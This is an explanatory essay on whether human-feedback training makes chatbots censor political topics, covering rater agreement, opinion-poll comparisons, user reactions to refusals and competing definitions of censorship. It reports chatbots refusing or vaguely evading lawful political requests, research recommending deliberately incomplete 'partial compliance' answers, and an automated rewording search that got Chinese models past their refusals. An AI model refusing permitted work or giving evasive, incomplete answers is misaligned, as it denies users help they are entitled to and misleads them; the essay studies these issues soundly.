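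Newer research on this workforce has focused on working conditions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of data workers in Kenya about their hours, pay and exposure to graphic content. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that psychological strain shifts raters' judgements in a consistent direction, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

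### What agreement of three in four means

Different patterns of disagreement could produce the 73% agreement rate among OpenAI's tested contractors. If every pair of answers divided them in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16. Two contractors picked at random would then both be in the majority 71% of the time and both in the minority 3% of the time, which adds up to roughly 73%. The average would also be 73% if all the contractors agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

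The average could also hide complete disagreement about politics. About 8% of the prompts asked for an opinion. If the contractors had split evenly on all of those and agreed 75% of the time on everything else, overall agreement would still be 73%.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the immigration essay to a refusal and 40% prefer the refusal. Two raters would then agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Since most comparisons had only one judge, about 40% of the labels on pairs like this would favour the refusal. If ten different raters each judged one such pair, there would be about a one in six chance that most of the labels favoured the refusal. The reward model could then learn to prefer refusals even though most raters don't. On another subject, chance could just as easily favour answering.

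Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors had fairly similar preferences. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Both figures are averages over mostly uncontroversial prompts.

### Models compared with opinion polls

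Researchers without access to the raters have compared the trained models with the public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they compared the distribution of probabilities a model assigned to the options with the distribution of answers in each of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means the two distributions match, and a score of 0 means they are as far apart as possible, as when a model always chooses "a great deal" and everyone in the group chooses "not at all".

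These are the scores by political ideology for a GPT-3 base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback:

| Group | Base model | After human-feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

After training, the model's answers were further from those of every group, but they had moved about twice as far from very conservative people as from liberals. The model often put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including approval of Joe Biden, which made its answers far more uniform than those of real liberals. On religion, however, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

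Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback resembled the InstructGPT contractors. They warned against concluding that the contractors were the cause, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed who trained its commercial models. A model from AI21 Labs, also trained on human feedback, stayed close to the base models, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a large shift.

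Reward models show more directly what rankings teach. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven openly available reward models score the possible answers to 493 of the Pew questions. Their scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and all seven favoured different groups in a fairly similar order. This fits poorly with the theory that liberal graduates impose their opinions through rankings. But leading commercial chatbots use other reward models, and the ones tested had learned to judge whole answers rather than bare survey options. Some of the pattern may also come from the underlying base models, since Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to people on low incomes.

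The liberal lean persisted in later chatbots. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a similar test in which GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. Fine-tuning on economic answers with a right-wing slant nearly closed the gap, while a left-wing slant widened it. Fine-tuning can therefore easily shift the lean in either direction without anyone ranking answers.

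Newer models aren't necessarily better at answering as members of the public. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered questions as 640 invented people. Every model missed the real survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-6-sol played Americans, 97% to 100% of its characters gave the same answer to three of the five questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) links this kind of caricature to post-training: base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Researchers can't repeat that comparison on the strongest models because companies don't release the base versions.

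Leading models contain a good deal of information about which groups hold which views. In tests on European polls reported in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of about four in five differences between a group and its country's average. If such a model leaves a group's view out of an answer, a lack of information about that view is a less likely explanation than it would have been in 2023.

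All these tests measure a model's opinions by making it choose from a list, so they are poor measures of whether it avoids topics. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely refused to answer, some in only 1% or 2% of cases. A chatbot could lean towards Democrats on such a test and still write a Republican's essay on request.

### What people reward in conversation

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers asked participants to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. Unlike a company's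 raters, the participants had no guidelines on what made a good answer.

Refusals lowered the ratings, and disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them by less. Together with length and formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Claude 2, which wrote none of the Facebook posts in the early 2024 audit, ranked better in open-ended conversations than in controversial ones.

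Participants disagreed about which model was best. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning when it appeared with three others chosen at random. Some people wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot that would argue with them, while others wanted a neutral one. A company that gives everyone the same default will disappoint one of these groups, regardless of who rates its chatbot's answers.

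### Perceived slant and the cost of neutrality

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare chatbots' answers to political questions without telling them which model wrote each one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school reported that participants perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

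Agreement across parties makes it harder to dismiss the result as Republicans objecting to answers they dislike. But the result measures perception and doesn't show that the models withheld anything, because a slanted answer can still include every argument a reader would want.

When the researchers also told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The answers also became more ambivalent, which is a drawback for someone who wants a clear case for one side. Anthropic's instruction to be even-handed had a similar drawback in Phan and colleagues' tests.

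### Reactions to being refused

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals directly. They recruited 480 Americans and collected 3,840 ratings of prepared answers to questions about such things as classic jokes, vaccines and inflation. Each participant pretended to have an innocent motive for some questions and a malicious one for others. Participants then rated the answers on several scales from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the researchers' regression estimates:

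| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Vague, general answer with no stated refusal | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Refusal alone | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

A bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points on a scale that spans six points, while a vague answer lowered it by 1.41. Zheng and colleagues call the vague answer "partial compliance" and recommend it as the best way to withhold something.

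That recommendation is troubling in light of the charge of censorship. The researchers defined the vague answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately incomplete, which is very close to evasion. Yet participants rated it about as transparent as an open refusal with a reason. They may have been judging how forthcoming the answer felt, since they could not easily tell what it had left out. A company that trained on users' satisfaction could therefore reduce complaints by replacing refusals with evasions, which are less honest.

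Reward models would often push chatbots the other way. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, plus GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked vague answers lowest. Several ranked bare refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. Nine chatbots in the study gave vague answers less often than other kinds of refusal.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse, because participants preferred full answers even when pretending to have a malicious purpose. None of the questions asked for a partisan essay, so the effect might be larger or smaller for politics.

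### OpenAI's survey on its own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

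The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These are the subjects where critics allege censorship, which makes the high average less reassuring. The figure may also be too high, because OpenAI chose the prompts and, as it acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

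OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, some written by a researcher and some by a model. It accepted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its stated reasons for caution suggest that participants wanted looser rules in some areas. OpenAI worried that permissive rules could allow large-scale manipulation, including targeted political persuasion, and noted that people who approved of an erotic answer hadn't been asked to weigh children's safety. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

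OpenAI has a point about scale, since a person who ranks one campaign message above a refusal may feel differently about a chatbot that writes a million of them. But the company made the final decision, so the survey only let the public advise on the limits of political speech.

### Why a majority for caution would settle little

A poll of what the public wants from chatbots can't settle whether they censor topics. Suppose 70% of people wanted chatbots to decline requests for one-sided political essays. This wouldn't prove censorship, because it wouldn't show that any chatbot declined such requests or that the public's preference was the reason. It wouldn't refute the charge either, because pooled rankings can override what a minority wants, and the other 30% would still go without their essays if chatbots did decline. A majority in favour of answering would be equally inconclusive, since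 a refusal that nobody wanted could be a training error.

A poll could test the narrower claim that raters impose a preference for caution that the public doesn't share. Researchers would need to give a company's raters and a representative sample of the public the same political answers and the same instructions. OpenAI's survey comes closest, but it compared the public with a model given the rules, not with raters.

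Results might depend on whether researchers asked people about chatbots in general or asked them to choose between answers. Before their conversations with chatbots, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study said how important qualities such as factual accuracy or reflecting their values were to them. Those statements were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing answers. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may account for some of this mismatch. People may also want rules for others that they don't want for themselves. For example, someone could sincerely tell a pollster that chatbots should stay out of politics, then be annoyed when one won't help with a letter opposing a housing development.

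Choices people make while using a chatbot can also be misleading. OpenAI found that users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Paid raters differ from both poll respondents and users because they judge answers to strangers' requests and lose nothing when the chatbot refuses. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves from a helpful assistant. That question encourages raters to think like users, who in these studies usually preferred to get an answer.

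## Does this count as censorship? The arguments

People who agree on what a chatbot has refused to write can still disagree about whether it censored anything, because they define censorship differently. Some use the word only for restrictions that a government has ordered. Others apply it to any refusal with a political motive, or to any restriction that human rights law would not allow, whoever is responsible.

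### Four definitions

Pan and Xu use the narrowest definition. In their study of Chinese models, censorship means "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". They include companies because modern censors typically leave enforcement to private firms. Under this definition, an American chatbot could refuse to discuss abortion, gun control and immigration without censoring anything, as long as no government required the refusals.

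Yadav and colleagues drop the requirement of a government order and define censorship as a refusal tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content, as opposed to one that protects people from harm. They leave out historical revisionism and selective framing, which they call soft censorship, because neither involves a refusal. Their definition depends on the reason for a refusal, which nobody can observe directly. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, for example, some of the refusals were replies that the model had no knowledge of a politician, which could have resulted from either a real lack of information or caution.

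The Oversight Board looks at effects. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to address harm to people's rights that they are involved in, even if they didn't intend it. Suppose a country punishes criticism of its king, and a chatbot refuses to criticise him for a user who lives elsewhere. The Board thinks the company may have extended an illegitimate law beyond that country's borders, even if no government asked for the refusal. It calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The Guiding Principles aren't legally binding on companies, so the accusation is that a company neglected a duty, which is a milder charge than breaking the law.

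In an April 2024 essay, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who ran that year's audit for The Future of Free Speech, concede the most to the companies. They accept that AI developers generally have the right to adopt restrictive rules, but object that the companies lack a "free speech culture". Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues later defined this as a willingness to foster open dialogue and engage diverse perspectives, and used 27 questions to score eight models on it. Grok 4 came first with 65% of the points and Alibaba's Qwen3 last with 22%. The score covers a company's policies and disclosures as well as its chatbot's answers. Mistral's model complied with 95% of the audit's prompts but got only 46%, because the company had made no explicit commitment to free expression and disclosed virtually nothing about its training.

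### The company as editor

One argument against the censorship charge is that a company deciding what its chatbot will write is exercising editorial judgement. Few people would accuse a newspaper of censorship for turning down an article, or a ghostwriter for declining a job. The author can publish elsewhere, and a user whose chatbot won't write a protest flyer can still write one.

This view has some support in American law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere just to improve the ideological balance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would hold if a company handed the decisions to an AI model, because it might be hard to identify a person who had made an expressive choice.

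Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to think it does. They rely partly on the rights of the company, but more on users' rights to receive information and to use a program to express themselves. Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, no person is expressing anything through a particular answer, because the company has built a chatbot that can produce almost any text and seldom knows what it will write next. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

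The term "editorial judgement" fits some restrictions much better than others. A company that writes a rule against campaign advertising has made a choice it can explain and defend. In 2022, Anthropic's assistant learned to give evasive answers because raters rewarded them, which Anthropic hadn't chosen and then tried to correct. A company can't easily call a refusal an editorial decision if it also calls it a bug. And if the best reason to protect chatbot output is the user's right to receive information, that right does little to justify a company morally in withholding information. It also gives the user no legal claim against the company, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

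### Government orders to change a chatbot's politics

A government order to make chatbots less biased could threaten speech more than the bias does. Under Pan and Xu's definition, a company that withholds lawful political answers is censoring if a regulator insists on it, but not if the company does so by its own choice.

The US executive order on "woke AI" is a relatively mild case, because the government is acting as a customer and customers may decide what to buy. But the law limits the conditions it can attach to its spending. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its position on prostitution in return for grants to fight AIDS. A condition on the model that an agency uses would probably be safer in court than a condition on how the vendor trains its public chatbot. If a company trains one model for everybody, though, the two conditions could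 have much the same effect.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement is harder to judge. In its favour, the law has long prohibited companies from deceiving their customers, and a company that advertised an objective chatbot while secretly slanting its answers might be deceiving them. But officials would have to decide which political answers were distorted, and people often ask chatbots about the government those officials work for. An opinion essay, Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, predicts that the executive order will encourage developers to train models that praise President Trump. That is speculation, and so, according to Calvert, is the premise that companies are distorting answers on purpose. But officials elsewhere have already objected to particular answers. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt report that India confronted Google after Gemini noted that some experts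 consider Prime Minister Modi's policies fascist.

Laws that don't name any topic can also make companies cautious. The Future of Free Speech warns that European Union rules give companies a reason to restrict lawful political content, because companies risk penalties if they fail to reduce "systemic risk". Yet one of those laws, the Digital Services Act, also requires very large platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression, which gives companies a reason to refuse fewer requests. FIRE wants the law to punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment, but not to restrict controversial topics.

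### Some selection is unavoidable

A chatbot could answer any question in many ways, and something has to determine which answer it gives. Without raters, that would be the mix of text used to train the base model, which people also selected. There is therefore no unfiltered original to return to, but this does little to justify any particular restriction, since a state censor also has to select. The important questions are which criteria a company uses and who chose them.

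The usual criteria are that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers at Anthropic proposed them in 2021, partly because they were "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that the words are too vague to serve as criteria. One example is the "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" in Constitutional AI's principles. Those qualities can conflict, as when a wise friend says something impolite, and none of them is the same as being harmless.

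They also argue that refusing can do harm. A chatbot's refusal to tell a story about a trans person implies that the subject is suspect. Hiring raters from many countries might not help much, because raters have an incentive to give the judgements they think their mostly Western employers want. And if a company decides which topics to refuse without involving users or people who represent them, it risks being paternalistic.

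The complaint about vagueness fits 2022 better than 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents about what they want from their chatbots on political questions, and OpenAI has at least surveyed the public. The complaint about paternalism is harder to answer, and greater precision could make it worse, because a company that defines harm more exactly also applies its own idea of harm more exactly to users who may not share it.

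### Other chatbots and other sources

One reply to the charge of censorship is that someone who gets a refusal can try a search engine, a library or another chatbot. This argument has become stronger since 2024, when Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt expected most people to end up using one of a handful of chatbots, especially ChatGPT or Gemini. In the Oversight Board's test, two of the ten models wrote every protest flyer and satirical poem that it requested. The argument mostly fails in China, where the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and the domestic alternatives are subject to the same regulator.

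Elsewhere, the main difficulty is that many products run on the same few models. The Oversight Board notes that a bank's customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a creative-writing app could all use the model behind a company's own chatbot. If the restriction is in the model's weights, businesses that build on the model may struggle to override it. A user who switches to another writing app may unknowingly be using the same model. This matters more for some products than others. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues consider strict limits appropriate for customer-service chatbots, and few people need a bank's chatbot to write political satire.

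Alternatives also help only if the user knows that something is missing. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt worries that heavy restrictions reduce "the diversity of perspective I can obtain". A person who asks for the arguments on immigration and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a fluent answer with half the arguments probably won't. The availability of other chatbots therefore answers complaints about refusals much better than it answers complaints about evasion or stance redirection.

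### Harmful speech and merely controversial speech

Even the companies' critics accept some refusals. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt would have chatbots refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is illegal. Their 2024 audit, by contrast, concerned what they called "soft" hate speech. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes their definition of it as speech that "may cause pain to members of communities but does not intend to harm".

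International human rights law offers a way to distinguish censorship from justified limits on speech. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and go no further than necessary. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared eight companies' published rules with this standard and found that xAI had no rule on hate speech. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI clearly specified which groups its rule protected, and none stated the rule's aim. Google told users not to engage in "hateful, or harmful activities", among other things. A rater with only that sentence as guidance could sincerely believe that a civil essay on immigration broke the rule, and mark it down.

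The standard doesn't fit chatbots exactly, because governments wrote it to limit themselves. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge that its application to private, back-and-forth conversations is uncertain. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue for looser rules for chatbots because an answer goes to one person who asked for it, and they would put the stricter controls on the social networks where people publish it. But a chatbot can also write a million tailored messages. Each could be lawful and harmless by itself, but OpenAI's concern about targeted persuasion is about large numbers of them.

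Companies reward a model for refusing dangerous requests and penalise it for refusing harmless ones. In *Technology Review* in October 2026, the journalist Arthur Holland Michel argued that as models get better at refusing to cause harm, they will also get better at stifling ideas that threaten only the people who make the rules. Guillaud (2026) summarises the article in French in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*.

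This argument is right that the technique works for whatever subject a company chooses. But a model that refuses accurately also blocks less lawful speech than one that reacts to the word "kill", so the danger comes more from the rules than from the accuracy. Refusals are also still easy to get around. Holland Michel stresses that they rest on probabilities and will never be completely reliable. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), an automated search for new wordings got Chinese-developed models to comply with the overwhelming majority of the English requests they had at first refused. This is of little help to ordinary users, who ask once and give up.

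Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI object to visible topic restrictions for another reason. They argue that if a company describes a ban on offensive jokes as "safety", people who resent the ban will also dismiss research into much graver dangers. They want companies to admit when a restriction mainly protects the company from lawsuits, and to use different words for different kinds of safety work. The evidence of damage is thin, mostly hostile posts on social media, and others in the field doubt that a few restrictions change anyone's mind. One proposed remedy is to leave unwanted material out of the training text, on the grounds that users find this less oppressive than a refusal. This is troubling, since users would find it less oppressive largely because they couldn't see it.

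### The definitions applied to four cases

Suppose a Chinese chatbot refuses a question about Tiananmen Square because the law requires it to. Another chatbot has learned from raters to answer questions about immigration with generalities. A third declines election questions and cites its company's rule against answering them, much like the one Google published in December 2023. A user in Australia asks a chatbot for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and gets only an apology.

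| Is it censorship? | Chinese legal requirement | Evasion learned from raters | Published election rule | Unexplained refusal about the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Yes | No | No | Only if a government required it |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes | No, because the chatbot doesn't openly refuse | Yes, if the subject's political sensitivity is the reason | Probably |
| Oversight Board | Yes | Only if it reproduces a state's restrictions | No, though the rule may be broader than human rights law allows | Possibly, by proxy |
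| Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt | Yes | A sign of a weak free speech culture | Within the company's rights, but a weak culture if the rule is broad | A sign of a weak free speech culture |

All four definitions cover the Chinese case. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* adds to the evidence that the state's priorities are behind such refusals, because refusals by Chinese-developed models share two known features of Chinese censorship, a focus on domestic politics and a concern with collective action. The match is imperfect, since the models also refuse political criticism that doesn't call on anyone to organise.

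The definitions disagree about the king example because nobody outside the company knows whether the refusal came from a government complaint, the company's fear of legal trouble, the training text or a rater who worried about a protester going to prison. Pan and Xu's verdict depends on the cause. The Oversight Board can criticise the refusal without knowing the cause, which is useful when companies disclose so little, but its approach doesn't distinguish a rater's concern for a protester from an executive's compliance with a government.

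Under Yadav and colleagues' definition, a company that openly declines election questions is censoring, but one whose chatbot quietly dodges them is not. That would reward companies for evasion, which already happens. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Chinese-developed models refused less and deflected more when researchers switched from English to Chinese prompts.

Censorship, in the ordinary sense of the word, doesn't require a government order. People commonly call Hollywood's old Hays Code censorship, although the studios imposed it on themselves. But the studios did decide to keep certain things off the screen. When raters accidentally teach a chatbot to evade a subject, and the company doesn't want it to, nobody has made such a decision, so "censorship" is a misleading name. The name becomes fairer if the company learns that its chatbot avoids a lawful subject and chooses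 to leave it that way.

### Whether anyone tells the user

Critics usually accuse chatbots of censoring quietly, but whether a restriction is disclosed is a separate question from whether it is justified. Google's election rule restricted a great deal, but Google announced it. When a chatbot leaves one argument out of a summary, the restriction is very small, but users aren't told. Hiding a justified restriction can still be wrong, and announcing a bad rule doesn't justify it.

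The Oversight Board has made the most detailed proposals. It wants companies to tell users clearly when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. It also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model from training onwards, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law.

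There are precedents for this. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove posts. In 2024, following a recommendation from the Board, Meta began telling users whether it had removed a post because of a government request. Social media companies also block some posts only in the country whose law forbids them. An AI company could limit a filter or a hidden instruction to one country in the same way, but it could not so easily limit behavior that training has built into the model's weights.

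Learned habits also make it hard to notify users why an answer was withheld. A filter can record which rule it applied, so the company can tell the user the reason. A chatbot that learned from raters to evade questions has no such record, and its habit fits none of the four causes on the Oversight Board's list. Asking the chatbot to explain itself would not solve this, because its stated reasons are unreliable. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that a sincere explanation would probably have to refer to the RLHF process.

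Companies would have to test their models for learned avoidance and publish what they find. The Oversight Board asks them to check for restrictive behavior at every stage of development and to share the results with the businesses that build on their models. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies to say which topics they test for refusals and how they weigh the trade-offs. Publishing the raters' instructions would be most directly relevant to the charge against human ranking.

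Companies usually justify saying little about their chatbots' rules by citing commercial secrecy and the risk of helping people evade safeguards. That risk is serious for instructions about weapons but much weaker for politics, since telling users that a chatbot declined to write a flyer because of a rule about monarchs doesn't make them more dangerous.

In the United States, a legal duty to disclose could conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated it by requiring large social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that made AI companies explain their rules on political answers would probably face the same challenge.
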